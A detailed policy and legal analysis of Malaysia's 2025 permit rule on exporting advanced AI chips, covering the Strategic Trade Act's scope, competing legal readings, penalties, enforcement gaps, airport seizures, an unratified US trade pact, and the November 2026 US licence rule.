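The Act controls three kinds of movement. The Government of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) defines them as follows:

- **Export** means taking goods out of Malaysia by land, sea or air, or loading them for that purpose. It also includes sending technology abroad electronically.
- **Transhipment** means unloading goods that arrived from abroad and reloading them to leave again, under shipping documents that cover the whole journey.
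- **Bringing in transit** means bringing goods into Malaysia on their way to another country, whether or not anyone unloads them. A foreign ship that merely passes through Malaysian waters under international law does not count.

Section 9 forbids all three for a "strategic item" unless the person has a permit. The minister lists strategic items by publishing an order in the official gazette. A listed item needs a permit regardless of the buyer or the intended use.

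Section 12 is a catch-all control on unlisted items. It applies when a person knows or has reason to believe that an item "will or may be used" for a restricted activity, or when the authorities have told the person so. The person must then notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping. Officials can refuse the shipment, allow it, or require a permit. The duty to notify covered only exports in the 2010 bill, but MITI's *FAQ* on the Act now applies it to transhipment and transit as well.

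The reach of section 12 depends on the term "restricted activity", which the Act defines in two ways. The first is any activity that supports weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons) or their delivery systems, from development and production to storage. The second is taking part in transactions with people engaged in such activities. For example, a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead is covered, but software that helps soldiers aim artillery is not obviously covered.

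Section 12 therefore does not cover most of what Washington worries about in China. Training a chatbot or recommending videos is not a restricted activity, and even a conventional military use, such as steering drones, might not qualify. The second meaning extends the section's coverage somewhat, because a sale to an institute that designs nuclear missiles could count even if the institute wanted the chips for something unrelated, such as payroll. But the exporter would need some reason to think the buyer did such work.

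### Which chips the rule covers

The rule is MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025). The Strategic Trade Controller is the official who runs the permit system. An annex to the Directive lists the chips it covers, using total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, the same measures as the American rules.

The upper tier uses the American thresholds: a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The annex excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. It includes computers, circuit boards and encryption equipment that contain a qualifying chip, so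 exporters cannot avoid the rule by shipping complete servers.

An H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, is far above the threshold. Nvidia's older A100 is just above it, at about 5,000. The RTX 5090 gaming chip is also covered, because the exclusion for chips outside data centres applies only up to 4,800.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, falls slightly short of the lower tier. It performs about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2,368, and its performance density is about 2.9, and both figures are too low. Washington restricted the H20 separately in April 2025, then agreed to let Nvidia resume sales in the same week that Malaysia issued its rule. In W.Media's *Malaysia’s chip restrictions still stay despite lifting of ban on sales* (2025), the Malaysian law firm Wong & Partners correctly said that the American decision did not change the Directive,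 but the Directive had never affected the H20.

The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the main Malaysian category copies the scope of its American equivalent. Exporters could therefore use the classification they already had from the manufacturer. But American law requires a licence to ship an H100 to China because of what the chip is and where it is going, while the Directive requires a permit only if the shipper also knows or suspects something about how the chip will be used.

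MITI's press statement referred only to chips "of US origin", but the Directive has no such limit, as several law firms pointed out. In principle, it would apply to a powerful Huawei chip leaving Malaysia. The wider wording is easier to apply, because a trader could otherwise dispute whether an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan is American.

### Why MITI did not simply list the chips

MITI could have avoided the problem of suspected use by adding AI chips to the Strategic Items List when it revised the list. The revised list took effect on 2 June 2025, ten weeks after the minister's interview and six weeks before the Directive. According to MITI's *Announcements* (2025), companies had a month's notice of the new list and had to register affected products again. The Directive, by contrast, took effect on the day it was published.

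Malaysia likely chose the Directive partly because it was faster. Another likely reason is that the list, according to MITI's FAQ, follows international export control regimes and United Nations resolutions, while the thresholds for AI chips were American policy. Adding those thresholds to the list would have meant adopting American rules more openly.

MITI presented the Directive as a stopgap while it reviewed whether to list the chips. The WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), which records a July 2026 notification by Malaysia, describes the chips as "unlisted strategic goods", so they were apparently still unlisted a year later.

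Some AI servers may need a permit anyway because the Strategic Items List already includes certain encryption equipment and high-performance electronics. Baker McKenzie advises exporters to check their products against the list whatever the Directive says. If a server matches one of these entries, section 9 applies regardless of what the exporter suspects. MITI said in March that the chips in the Singapore case were not on the list, so this would not have helped prosecutors there, but it could make some other cases easier to prosecute.

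### Notifying MITI and getting a permit

The duty falls on anyone who intends to export or tranship the covered chips, or bring them in transit. The Directive is addressed to exporters, intermediary companies and freight forwarders. In an invitation to a workshop it ran with the US State Department, MITI later told forwarders that the rule created a "legal liability" for them.

MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* sets out the procedure. The company checks its product against the annex, then emails an assessment form to the Strategic Trade Secretariat, the office in MITI that handles permits, at least 30 days before shipment. The form asks for the chip model and quantity, the end user, the intended use, the route and the final destination. Officials decide whether the company needs a permit and reply by email. The rule also applies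 in free zones, where Malaysia relaxes many customs requirements.

If MITI requires a permit, the company must attach the manufacturer's export control classification and a re-export licence from the country the chips came from. This may be the most powerful part of the Directive, because a trader who wanted to send H100s from Johor to Shenzhen would have to show a Malaysian official an American licence, and would almost certainly not have one. According to the ministry's FAQ, officials may deny a permit when the exporting country regulates the goods and has not approved the transaction.

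The requirement makes less sense for harmless shipments. In July 2025 an ordinary Thai company could receive H100s from Malaysia without an American licence, so its supplier would have had no licence to attach. The Directive makes no exception for such shipments, but the checklist on the assessment form requires the American licence only "if applicable", and officials presumably follow the checklist.

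A permit costs nothing, and MITI aims to decide within five working days of receiving a complete application. Companies with an approved compliance programme can apply for one permit to cover several shipments. For a legitimate exporter, the main burden is the 30-day wait.

### What counts as knowledge or suspicion

The Directive requires a person to notify MITI if they know that the chips are for a restricted activity, or have "reasonable grounds to suspect" that they are intended or likely to be used for one. It does not define reasonable grounds. Wong & Partners advises exporters to investigate the product, the buyer and the use, and to keep the evidence, because a company that never asked could not rely on its ignorance in an audit.

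The guideline gives four warning signs:

- large transactions with new or unknown companies
- goods going to a free zone with no clear onward destination
- buyers that are shell companies
- an unusually high number of chips for a data centre with no clear purpose

These are sensible signs of diversion, and several match the smuggling schemes that American prosecutors have described. But they are weak signs that the goods are meant for weapons of mass destruction. If a forwarder receives 200 servers from a month-old company in Kuala Lumpur, with instructions to send them to a warehouse in Hong Kong, it has good reason to suspect smuggling and might guess that the user is a Chinese internet company. That is a reason to refuse the job under American law, but not, without further evidence, to suspect a nuclear or missile programme.

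MITI states in its guideline that the Directive is meant to control chips with "potential military or WMD applications", but the Act's definition of a restricted activity does not include military use in general.

### Three versions of the same rule

MITI published three documents about the rule, and they describe different duties.

| Document | Chips covered | When the duty applies | What the company must do |
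|---|---|---|---|
| Press statement | High-performance AI chips of US origin | Every export, transhipment or transit | Get a permit |
| Directive | Chips above the thresholds, from any country | The company knows or reasonably suspects a restricted activity | Give 30 days' notice, then apply for a permit if MITI allows the shipment |
| Industry guideline | The same chips, and any that the company cannot classify | Every export, transhipment or transit | Send the form 30 days ahead, and get a permit if MITI requires one |

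The press statement is inconsistent. Its first sentence says that all exports of American AI chips need a permit, but the next correctly describes section 12, including the condition about knowledge and suspicion. News reports understandably led with the first claim.

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) gives the clearest legal analysis. The law firm says that, on a plain reading of the Directive and section 12, a person who neither knows of nor has reasonable grounds to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction does not have to notify anyone, though MITI might still demand notice in every case. Its summary of the procedure tells companies to send the form if the chips meet the thresholds and the shipment may involve a restricted activity. MITI's guideline does not include the second condition, so the firm has evidently added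 it to make the guideline fit the Act.

Baker McKenzie reaches a similar view. Because the Directive depends on possible involvement with weapons of mass destruction, the firm considers it unclear how closely MITI will examine exports for other purposes, including sales to Chinese technology companies for AI. Wong & Partners told W.Media that notice seemed necessary only where the exporter knew or suspected that such weapons were involved, but it is Baker McKenzie's member firm in Malaysia, so its view adds little independent support. A fourth firm, Donovan & Ho, repeats that all exports need a permit, then describes the suspicion test without reconciling the two.

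The narrow reading is very probably correct. Under the Act, only the minister can make an item strategic, and only by an order in the gazette. If the Controller could require a permit for every AI chip by directive, the Controller would be adding chips to the list without following that procedure. The ball bearing directive of December 2024 also supports this reading. It uses almost identical wording for four customs categories of ball bearings, and MITI did not announce that every exporter of ball bearings needed a permit.

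MITI's position in March 2025 is also hard to reconcile with the broad reading. Section 12 was already in force when the ministry said that nobody had breached the Act in the Singapore case. If section 12 did not then cover servers bound for China with no known weapons link, the July directive did not change that, because it restates the same test.

MITI has one reasonable counterargument, which is that the Directive has now informed every exporter, so every shipment needs notice. The duty in section 12 also arises when the authorities have informed a person that an item may be used for a restricted activity, and the Directive opens by notifying all exporters of a control on AI chips "that may be used in a restricted activity". But the Directive's third paragraph limits the duty to people who know or suspect, and that limit would be pointless if the opening paragraph had already put every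 exporter under the duty. The argument would be much stronger if MITI wrote to a particular company about a particular shipment, which it can do whenever it has intelligence about one.

Most lawyers would tell an honest company to send the form, because sending it is free and a mistake could mean prison, so the dispute matters mainly when officials catch someone who did not send it. A defendant accused of shipping servers to Shenzhen without notice could argue that the law required none because the buyer was an online retailer. Prosecutors would then have to find evidence of a weapons link or rely on another offence, such as a false customs declaration.

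### Penalties

| Offender | Intentional or knowing breach | Unintentional breach or breach without knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both | Up to 5 years in prison, a fine of up to RM5 million, or both |
| Company | Fine of up to RM20 million | Fine of up to RM10 million |

Under the 2010 text, the column that applies depends on whether the person knew that shipping without a permit is unlawful. The lower penalty still requires showing that the person knew or had reason to believe that the goods might go to a restricted activity. Somebody who suspected the goods were for a missile programme but had never heard of the permit rule would fall in the right-hand column.

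These amounts were minimums until 2017, when Parliament made them maximums in response to industry complaints about harsh penalties, according to Conventus Law (2017). The 2017 amendments also allowed MITI to create a system for settling offences without a trial, with the public prosecutor's consent, for up to half the maximum fine. The regulations for this system followed in 2022, according to MITI's *STA2010 Regulatory Updates* (2022).

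RM20 million was worth about US$4.7 million in July 2025, or around 1.2% of the value of the servers in the Singapore case. If a company could settle a chip offence under the 2022 regulations, it would pay at most about US$2.4 million, less than the US$3.2 million Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was paying for a single rack of Blackwell chips. Fines could add up if each shipment were a separate offence, but a company moving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of hardware could treat them as a cost of business.

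Prison and seizure are stronger deterrents than the fine. Officers enforcing the Act can search premises, copy records, detain a ship or aircraft, and seize the goods. Losing a US$7.6 million consignment would cost a smuggler more than the maximum fine. Under the 2017 amendments, goods count as exported once customs has cleared them to leave or someone has loaded them onto a vehicle about to depart, so officers can treat the shipment as an offence before it is out of reach.

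### Four test cases

How much the rule can do about diversion and renting is easiest to see by applying it to four situations.

| Situation | Is it a movement the Act controls? | Duty under the Directive | Duty under the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers sent from Johor to China | Yes, an export | Notice if the exporter knows or suspects a restricted activity | Form for every shipment |
| Servers from Taiwan passing through Malaysia to China | Yes, transit or transhipment | Notice on the same condition | Form for every shipment |
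| Servers moved between two sites in Johor | No | None | None |
| Servers that stay in Johor while a Chinese company rents them | No | None | None |

The rule was meant for servers sent to China. If the exporter follows MITI's guideline, officials learn the destination a month in advance and can ask for the American licence. A smuggler will not follow it. Exporters declare on a customs form whether their goods need a strategic trade permit, and a smuggler can describe AI servers as ordinary computers. Customs officers can check, but MITI's FAQ says they will allow an export to proceed while officials evaluate the goods. That may be reasonable for routine shipments, but the evaluation would come too late to stop AI chips from leaving for China.

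The narrow reading also affects the GB300 rack that apparently went from Malaysia to Shanghai after the rule took effect. On the broad reading, whoever sent it without a permit committed an offence under the Strategic Trade Act. On the narrow reading, a prosecutor would also need to show that the sender knew or had reason to believe the rack might support a restricted activity.

The Act normally lets strategic items pass through a free commercial zone without a permit if they stay in the zone and leave within 30 days. That exemption does not apply to unlisted items under section 12. AI chips in servers that spend two days in Kuala Lumpur on the way from Taipei to China can therefore face a stricter rule than many goods on the Strategic Items List.

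The permit rule is hard to enforce. A forwarder in Kuala Lumpur may know only what is in the shipping documents, and so has less reason than anyone to suspect a restricted activity. The rule also requires 30 days' notice, far longer than most cargo spends in transit, so honest shippers would probably use another airport. Dishonest shippers would rely on nobody opening the crate. The rule still has some benefit for Malaysia, which wants to stop smugglers using its ports, but it may not reduce the number of chips reaching China.

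Under MITI's FAQ, goods count as exports only if they physically leave the country. Selling them to a buyer elsewhere in Malaysia or moving them into a free trade zone requires no permit. A company could take delivery of 100 servers at a data centre in Johor, truck them to a warehouse near the port and sell them to a second Malaysian company, all without telling MITI.

In March, Washington had asked Malaysia to make sure that servers reached the right data centre and stayed there. But the permit rule applies only when someone prepares to take the servers out of the country. By then the original buyer may no longer be involved, and the exporter may be a company set up for a single shipment.

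The rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia and uses them remotely in the ordinary way, because the chips never leave the country. But Wong & Partners warned that sending technology abroad through cloud services or remote data processing "could trigger regulatory scrutiny" under the Act. The warning has a basis in the Act, which treats the electronic transmission of technology as an export and includes software in its definition of technology. A finished AI model that a customer downloads to China might arguably count as an export.

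But the warning has little practical effect on most rentals. The Directive lists only hardware, so section 12 would still require a link to weapons of mass destruction for an unlisted technology such as a model's weights. A neocloud that knowingly trained a model for a missile laboratory could be liable under the Act, as it could have been before July 2025. But it would not have to notify MITI if it rented the same servers to ByteDance for work on video recommendations.

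### No control on imports

The most important omission is imports. The Strategic Trade Act does not control them, and MITI's FAQ says the Strategic Trade Secretariat has no authority to issue an import permit. Wong & Partners confirmed that the Directive does not expressly regulate imports of AI chips or the chips already installed in Malaysian data centres. A company could bring in 10,000 H100s without telling the Secretariat who would own them, where they would go or who would use them.

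The United States had asked Malaysia to monitor AI chips entering the country, but the permit rule regulated only those leaving it. Monitoring exports alone is much less effective, because officials cannot notice that servers are missing unless they know which servers should be there. Customs declarations record imports, but the rule did not create a register linking those declarations to particular data centres, or require buyers to report later sales. If a smuggler misdescribed servers on export, the Secretariat would have no record of its own that they had been in Malaysia.

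## Permits, trade talks and continued growth, August 2025 to October 2026

Malaysia is not known to have introduced any new control on AI chips between the permit rule of July 2025 and the end of October 2026. Customs officers began seizing servers at the country's main airport, but the first known seizure came almost 11 months after the rule took effect. In the same period, Malaysia signed a trade agreement that would have committed it to American export controls, but did not ratify it. Meanwhile, the US government made it easier to sell some AI chips directly to China.

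### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 5 June 2026, customs officers found 72 servers with AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport. The servers had been declared as "computer components" and were to be sent on to another Asian country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October, they found another 30 servers in the same zone, AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports.

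| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Total value | RM52.9m | RM49.5m |
| Value per server | about US$180,000 | about US$400,000 |
| Declared as | Computer components | Electronic components |
| Next destination | Another Asian country | Another Asian country |

The October servers were worth more than twice as much each, which suggests newer chips, although neither report names a model. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had paid about US$245,000 for an H100 server.

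The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, linked both shipments to a syndicate behind at least five smuggling attempts, with seizures totalling more than RM100 million. The June and October shipments were together worth RM102.4 million, so the other cases were probably small, unless the total was well above RM100 million.

Customs believes the syndicate used Malaysia as a stopover to avoid restrictions when shipping the servers onward, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Officials did not name the final destination. China is the obvious candidate, since most other Asian buyers had little reason to disguise the goods.

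The seizures are the best evidence that Malaysia enforced its rule at all, and they show that a false declaration does not always get servers through the airport. But if each server held eight chips, the two shipments contained about 800 chips, compared with a central estimate of 140,000 smuggled into China from all countries in 2024. It is unclear whether the officers were making routine checks or acting on a tip-off. Routine checks would deter smugglers more, because informers are easier to avoid than random inspections.

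### No public count of permits or prosecutions

There is no known public figure for how many companies have notified the trade ministry, MITI, of AI chip shipments, or how many permits it has granted or refused, so it is hard to judge how exporters read the rule. Many notifications for harmless shipments would mean that exporters were following MITI's guideline. If there were almost none, exporters were either ignoring the rule or following the narrower reading, that a company must notify MITI only if it knows or suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction.

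Customs evidently favours the broad reading. In both airport cases, officials said that re-exporting the servers required a permit, and they did not publicly mention a weapons link in either. A court may never have to decide whether they were right, because prosecutors could charge the shippers with making a false declaration instead. No prosecution under the permit rule is publicly known. In each case, customs called in a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment to assist the investigation, but no charges were reported.

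Malaysia also closed an earlier inquiry into reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in Malaysia to develop AI. This was apparently the company whose engineers brought hard drives in their suitcases. The government found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced chips, The Straits Times reports. Renting the servers was legal in Malaysia, so this finding does not contradict the published account of what the engineers did.

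MITI's visits to data centres could in principle reveal missing servers. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but inspectors need a record of which chips should be there, and Malaysia had none. Inspectors can also be fooled. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly set up non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm.

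In August 2026 Pinsent Masons cited a Financial Times report that Malaysia had increased its monitoring of how data centres used chips. Whatever it involved, this monitoring had not established where the chips were. On 19 November the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would review whether chips brought into the country had been re-exported and whether those shipments were lawful, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). By then the permit rule had been in force for 16 months.

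### Why the chips stayed off the Strategic Items List

In July 2025 MITI was reviewing whether to add AI chips to the Strategic Items List, according to The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025). Listing them would have settled the question of what an exporter must know or suspect.

A year later the review had apparently not led to a listing. In its notification of 17 July 2026 to the World Trade Organization, Malaysia put the chips in the same category of unlisted goods as ball bearings, according to WTO's *Malaysia #11043 (v.1)* (2026). MITI had issued its directive on bearings in December 2024, so goods can evidently remain under one of these supposedly temporary directives for more than 18 months.

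The notification also gives some support to the narrow reading of the rule. Malaysia cited United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, not American export controls, as its commitment outside the WTO. That resolution aims to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. But the WTO entry describes the measure as "non-automatic licensing", which fits MITI's claim that exports need permits.

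The Strategic Trade Act's 30-day exemption for free commercial zones covers listed items but not unlisted ones. Both seized shipments were in a free trade zone on their way to another country. If the exemption applied there, adding the chips to the list without changing the exemption could make this route easier to use.

MITI's broader overhaul of the Strategic Trade Act might have offered another route. Donovan & Ho said the amendments were proposed for 2026, but it is unclear whether the government put them to parliament.

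### What trade statistics can and cannot show

Trade statistics might show signs of diversion. If Malaysia imported far more servers than its data centres could hold, or suddenly exported many more to Hong Kong, investigators would have good reason to look closer. They could also compare Taiwan's recorded exports to Malaysia with Malaysia's recorded imports from Taiwan. A fall in Malaysia's exports after July 2025 might suggest that the permit rule had discouraged some shippers.

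The data are too coarse to settle the matter. The international customs code groups AI servers with other computers and computer parts. Malaysia's notification to the WTO gives only "00" where the customs code for the chips would normally go. A rise in computer exports could also be entirely legitimate, since companies such as Wiwynn build servers in Johor for customers abroad.

Statistics are even less useful for the shipments that customs most wants to catch. A smuggler who declares servers as electronic components also puts them in the wrong category of the trade data. Goods that change planes in a free zone may not count as Malaysian imports or exports. The 102 servers seized at the airport could therefore have passed through Malaysia without appearing as servers in its trade figures. Renting servers does not appear in figures for goods because the servers stay where they are.

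### What Malaysia promised in the trade agreement

On 26 October 2025 President Donald Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur. Its commitments on chips went well beyond the permit rule. The full text is in The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025).

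| Subject | What Malaysia would do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Align with all unilateral American controls in force, and make sure its companies do not undermine them | Through its own regulatory process |
| American blacklists | Cooperate on restricting deals with companies on the Entity List and Treasury sanctions lists | Consistent with its own law |
| Foreign investment | Explore a system for reviewing investments for security risks | Only has to explore it |
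| American import restrictions on third countries | Adopt measures with an equivalent effect, for a shared security concern | May agree a timetable instead |

The first commitment was the strongest. To match the American rules on chips bound for China, Malaysia would have had to drop its test of knowledge or suspicion. It might also have had to copy the headquarters test, which restricts sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The Strategic Trade Act does not cover sales within Malaysia, so copying that test would probably have required new legislation. The phrase "in force" does not make clear whether Malaysia would have had to follow controls that Washington adopted later.

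In return, the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when administering its own export controls, but it did not promise to keep supplying chips to Johor. *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, a fact sheet from the Office of the US Trade Representative, describes the commitment more mildly as "cooperating on export controls and investment security".

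Another article of the agreement could have made it harder to track chips. Malaysia agreed not to use import licensing in a way that restricts American goods, and not to make any discretionary licensing unduly burdensome. A simple import register might have been acceptable, and Washington probably would not have objected to a measure it had asked for. Nvidia's chips might not count as American goods if they came from Taiwan. Still, a Malaysian official who wanted to avoid import permits could have cited the agreement.

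The agreement was to take effect 60 days after both governments confirmed completing their legal procedures. It had no court or arbitration panel. If one side thought the other had broken a promise, it could act under its own law, after consultations where practicable. Either side could leave with 180 days' notice. In practice, Washington would have enforced the agreement mainly through tariffs.

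### Criticism in Malaysia and the failure to ratify

The agreement met strong opposition in Malaysia. Hector (2025) argued on a Malaysian blog that it effectively ended the country's policy of non-alignment by requiring it to copy American sanctions. This overstates some of the obligations. The duty to match American measures against third countries concerned import restrictions, and the clause on blacklists required cooperation within Malaysian law, not automatic bans. But Hector was right about the export control clause, which would have tied Malaysia to rules that another government wrote without its involvement.

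Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, who negotiated the agreement as trade minister, acknowledged before leaving office that it was lopsided, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. Malaysia had accepted it to limit the American tariff on its goods to 19%, instead of the 25% Trump had threatened in July 2025.

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law used to impose these tariffs did not authorise them. Zafrul's successor, Johari Ghani, responded that Malaysia had signed the agreement but not ratified it, as The Vibes' *Putrajaya adopts cautious stance after US court overturns Trump tariffs* (2026) reports. In March he said the agreement was "no longer there", according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026).

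The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) described the agreement as still unratified in June. In July, Johari said he would consult members of parliament before the government decided whether to ratify it, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

These statements are hard to reconcile, but "unratified" is the better description. The court struck down the tariffs that had persuaded Malaysia to sign, but did not rule on the agreement itself. Either way, the agreement never took effect, so Malaysia was never bound to follow American export controls, including those on chips.

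The tariff threat then returned on different grounds. From 24 July 2026 the United States imposed tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 economies over forced labour, with Malaysia at 10%, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026). Yusof (2026) reported in *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* that the lower rate depended on promised labour reforms, and that Washington was also investigating whether Malaysia had excess industrial capacity. By late November Malaysia expected the talks to continue into early 2027 and wanted to keep its total tariff at or below 19%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026). Washington still had trade leverage over Malaysia, but it did not cite chips as a reason for these tariffs.

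### Washington loosens its rules on China

The Commerce Department did not issue its draft rule on Malaysia and Thailand in this period, and it is not known to have explained why. MITI's permit rule may have given it grounds to wait. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025) noted that the permit rule followed reports of the American plan. But a Malaysian rule could not have resolved American concerns about Thailand. Another possible reason is that the draft conflicted with Trump adviser David Sacks's argument that limits on American chips would drive countries towards Huawei. This explanation fits better with what Washington did next.

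On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing applications to sell certain AI chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The change applied to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800.

Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), the exporter had to certify that American customers would not face delays, and its shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the amount it had shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips. The buyer had to screen its own customers, and the application had to list remote users based in China or owned by Chinese companies.

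BIS applied the new policy only to chips exported from the United States to China and Macau. It kept the presumption of refusal for chips re-exported from other countries and for Chinese-headquartered companies buying chips outside China. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Johor. A Malaysian company seeking to sell its used H200s to the same buyer in Shanghai would still expect a refusal.

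This could have reduced demand for smuggled H200s by giving Chinese buyers a legal source, but it gave them no legal source of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Each chip in a GB300 rack has a TPP of about 60,000, almost three times the limit, so smugglers still had a reason to send racks like the one later found in Shanghai.

By November 2026 the United States had approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including some that the Pentagon had linked to China's military, according to Mathrubhumi's *US Approves Over 879,000 AI Chips for Chinese Firms* (2026). That is about six times the central estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. Some of the approved chips may not have been delivered, but officials in Kuala Lumpur could understandably have wondered why they should work hard to stop a few hundred chips at the airport.

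Some members of Congress wanted stricter controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The technique estimates a chip's distance from trusted servers by timing the chip's responses. No such requirement appears to have been in force by September 2026, when Avellar and Grunewald still classed the technique as new and unused in export control. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed in June 2026 by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would write into law a licence requirement for chip exports to "countries of concern". An administration would find a statutory requirement harder to relax than a BIS rule.

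BIS also had limited means to enforce its existing rules. Avellar and Grunewald say its budget is relatively small and its technology outdated. The administration requested US$450 million for the bureau for the 2027 financial year, which they say would not fully close the gap even if Congress approved it.

### Did Malaysia slow down because the pressure eased?

Malaysia's rule-making slowed. The permit rule came 112 days after the minister's account of the American request, but the chips were still unlisted 368 days after the rule. In the meantime, Washington shelved its draft rule, relaxed its policy on China and lost the legal basis for the tariffs that had brought Malaysia into negotiations. The slowdown is what one would expect if Malaysia acted mainly in response to American threats.

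The delay has other explanations, however. Adding American thresholds to the Strategic Items List was likely to take longer than issuing a directive. Malaysia also changed trade ministers, and the trade agreement that would have required closer alignment was unpopular. The overhaul of the Strategic Trade Act began before the American request, so its delay is poor evidence that MITI was responding to Washington.

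American pressure continued. Prosecutors brought new smuggling cases in November 2025, March 2026 and October 2026. In May 2026 BIS reaffirmed that Chinese-owned companies needed licences wherever they were, and Nvidia removed many Asian customers from its list during the year. Most of this pressure fell on companies. It could make individual exporters more careful without requiring the Malaysian government to write new rules or setting a deadline for them.

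Malaysian enforcement also moved in the opposite direction from rule-making. Both known airport seizures happened in 2026, well after Washington had relaxed its China policy. Customs may have needed time to train officers and gather intelligence, or the syndicate may have become careless. Either way, the seizures don't fit a simple account in which Malaysia relaxed whenever Washington did.

Malaysia had little commercial reason to go further. The permit rule had almost no effect on data centres that kept their servers in the country, and investment continued. According to Teoh, data centres made up RM95.8 billion, or 43.9%, of all investment approved in the first half of 2026. The nine-month total of RM123.5 billion implies only about RM28 billion in the third quarter, down from an average of RM48 billion in the first two. Approvals are uneven, so one weak quarter may mean little, but the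 drop came before the American licence rule of November.

The most plausible explanation is that the permit rule had dealt with the immediate threat. In July 2025 Malaysia faced a draft licence rule and a 1 August tariff deadline. Over the next 15 months it faced no comparable public threat over chips, and stricter rules would have risked driving away Chinese customers.

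## The American licence rule and blacklist of November 2026

In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for AI chips going to Malaysia, a measure it had considered but not adopted in July 2025. The rule also covers Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and it restricts renting AI chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. It took effect on 19 November. Four days later the Commerce Department announced that it was blacklisting Megaspeed and six other companies.

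### The Nvidia scandal and the timing of the rule

The rule followed a scandal at Nvidia. News reports tied the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, a neocloud that had arranged large computing deals with an Alibaba subsidiary. He acknowledged a personal relationship with her and resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, on 23 November. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (CNA, 2026) describes the company as closely tied to an espionage investigation involving Nvidia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Morrison Foerster notes that observers in Washington predicted intense congressional scrutiny of how the administration had handled chip diversion.

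The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its contents. Officials had been working on the rule for some time. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had reported that the administration might share a remote access rule with industry as soon as September, and the licence requirement for Malaysia and Thailand resembles the draft of July 2025. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that it could help the department answer its critics.

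The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but did not write it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. (The rule uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, following an executive order.) Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. BIS officials must now interpret and enforce it.

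BIS published the 132-page document as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. But BIS had also used it for the chip controls of 2022 and 2023, so its use here is weak evidence of haste. The comment period closes on 19 January 2027, and BIS could revise the rule after that.

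### How an export rule can cover renting

American export law covers goods, software and technology, and renting out computing power does not obviously transfer any of them. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule keeps that position but narrows it. BIS still regulates the supply of chips, but it now considers who will use them remotely.

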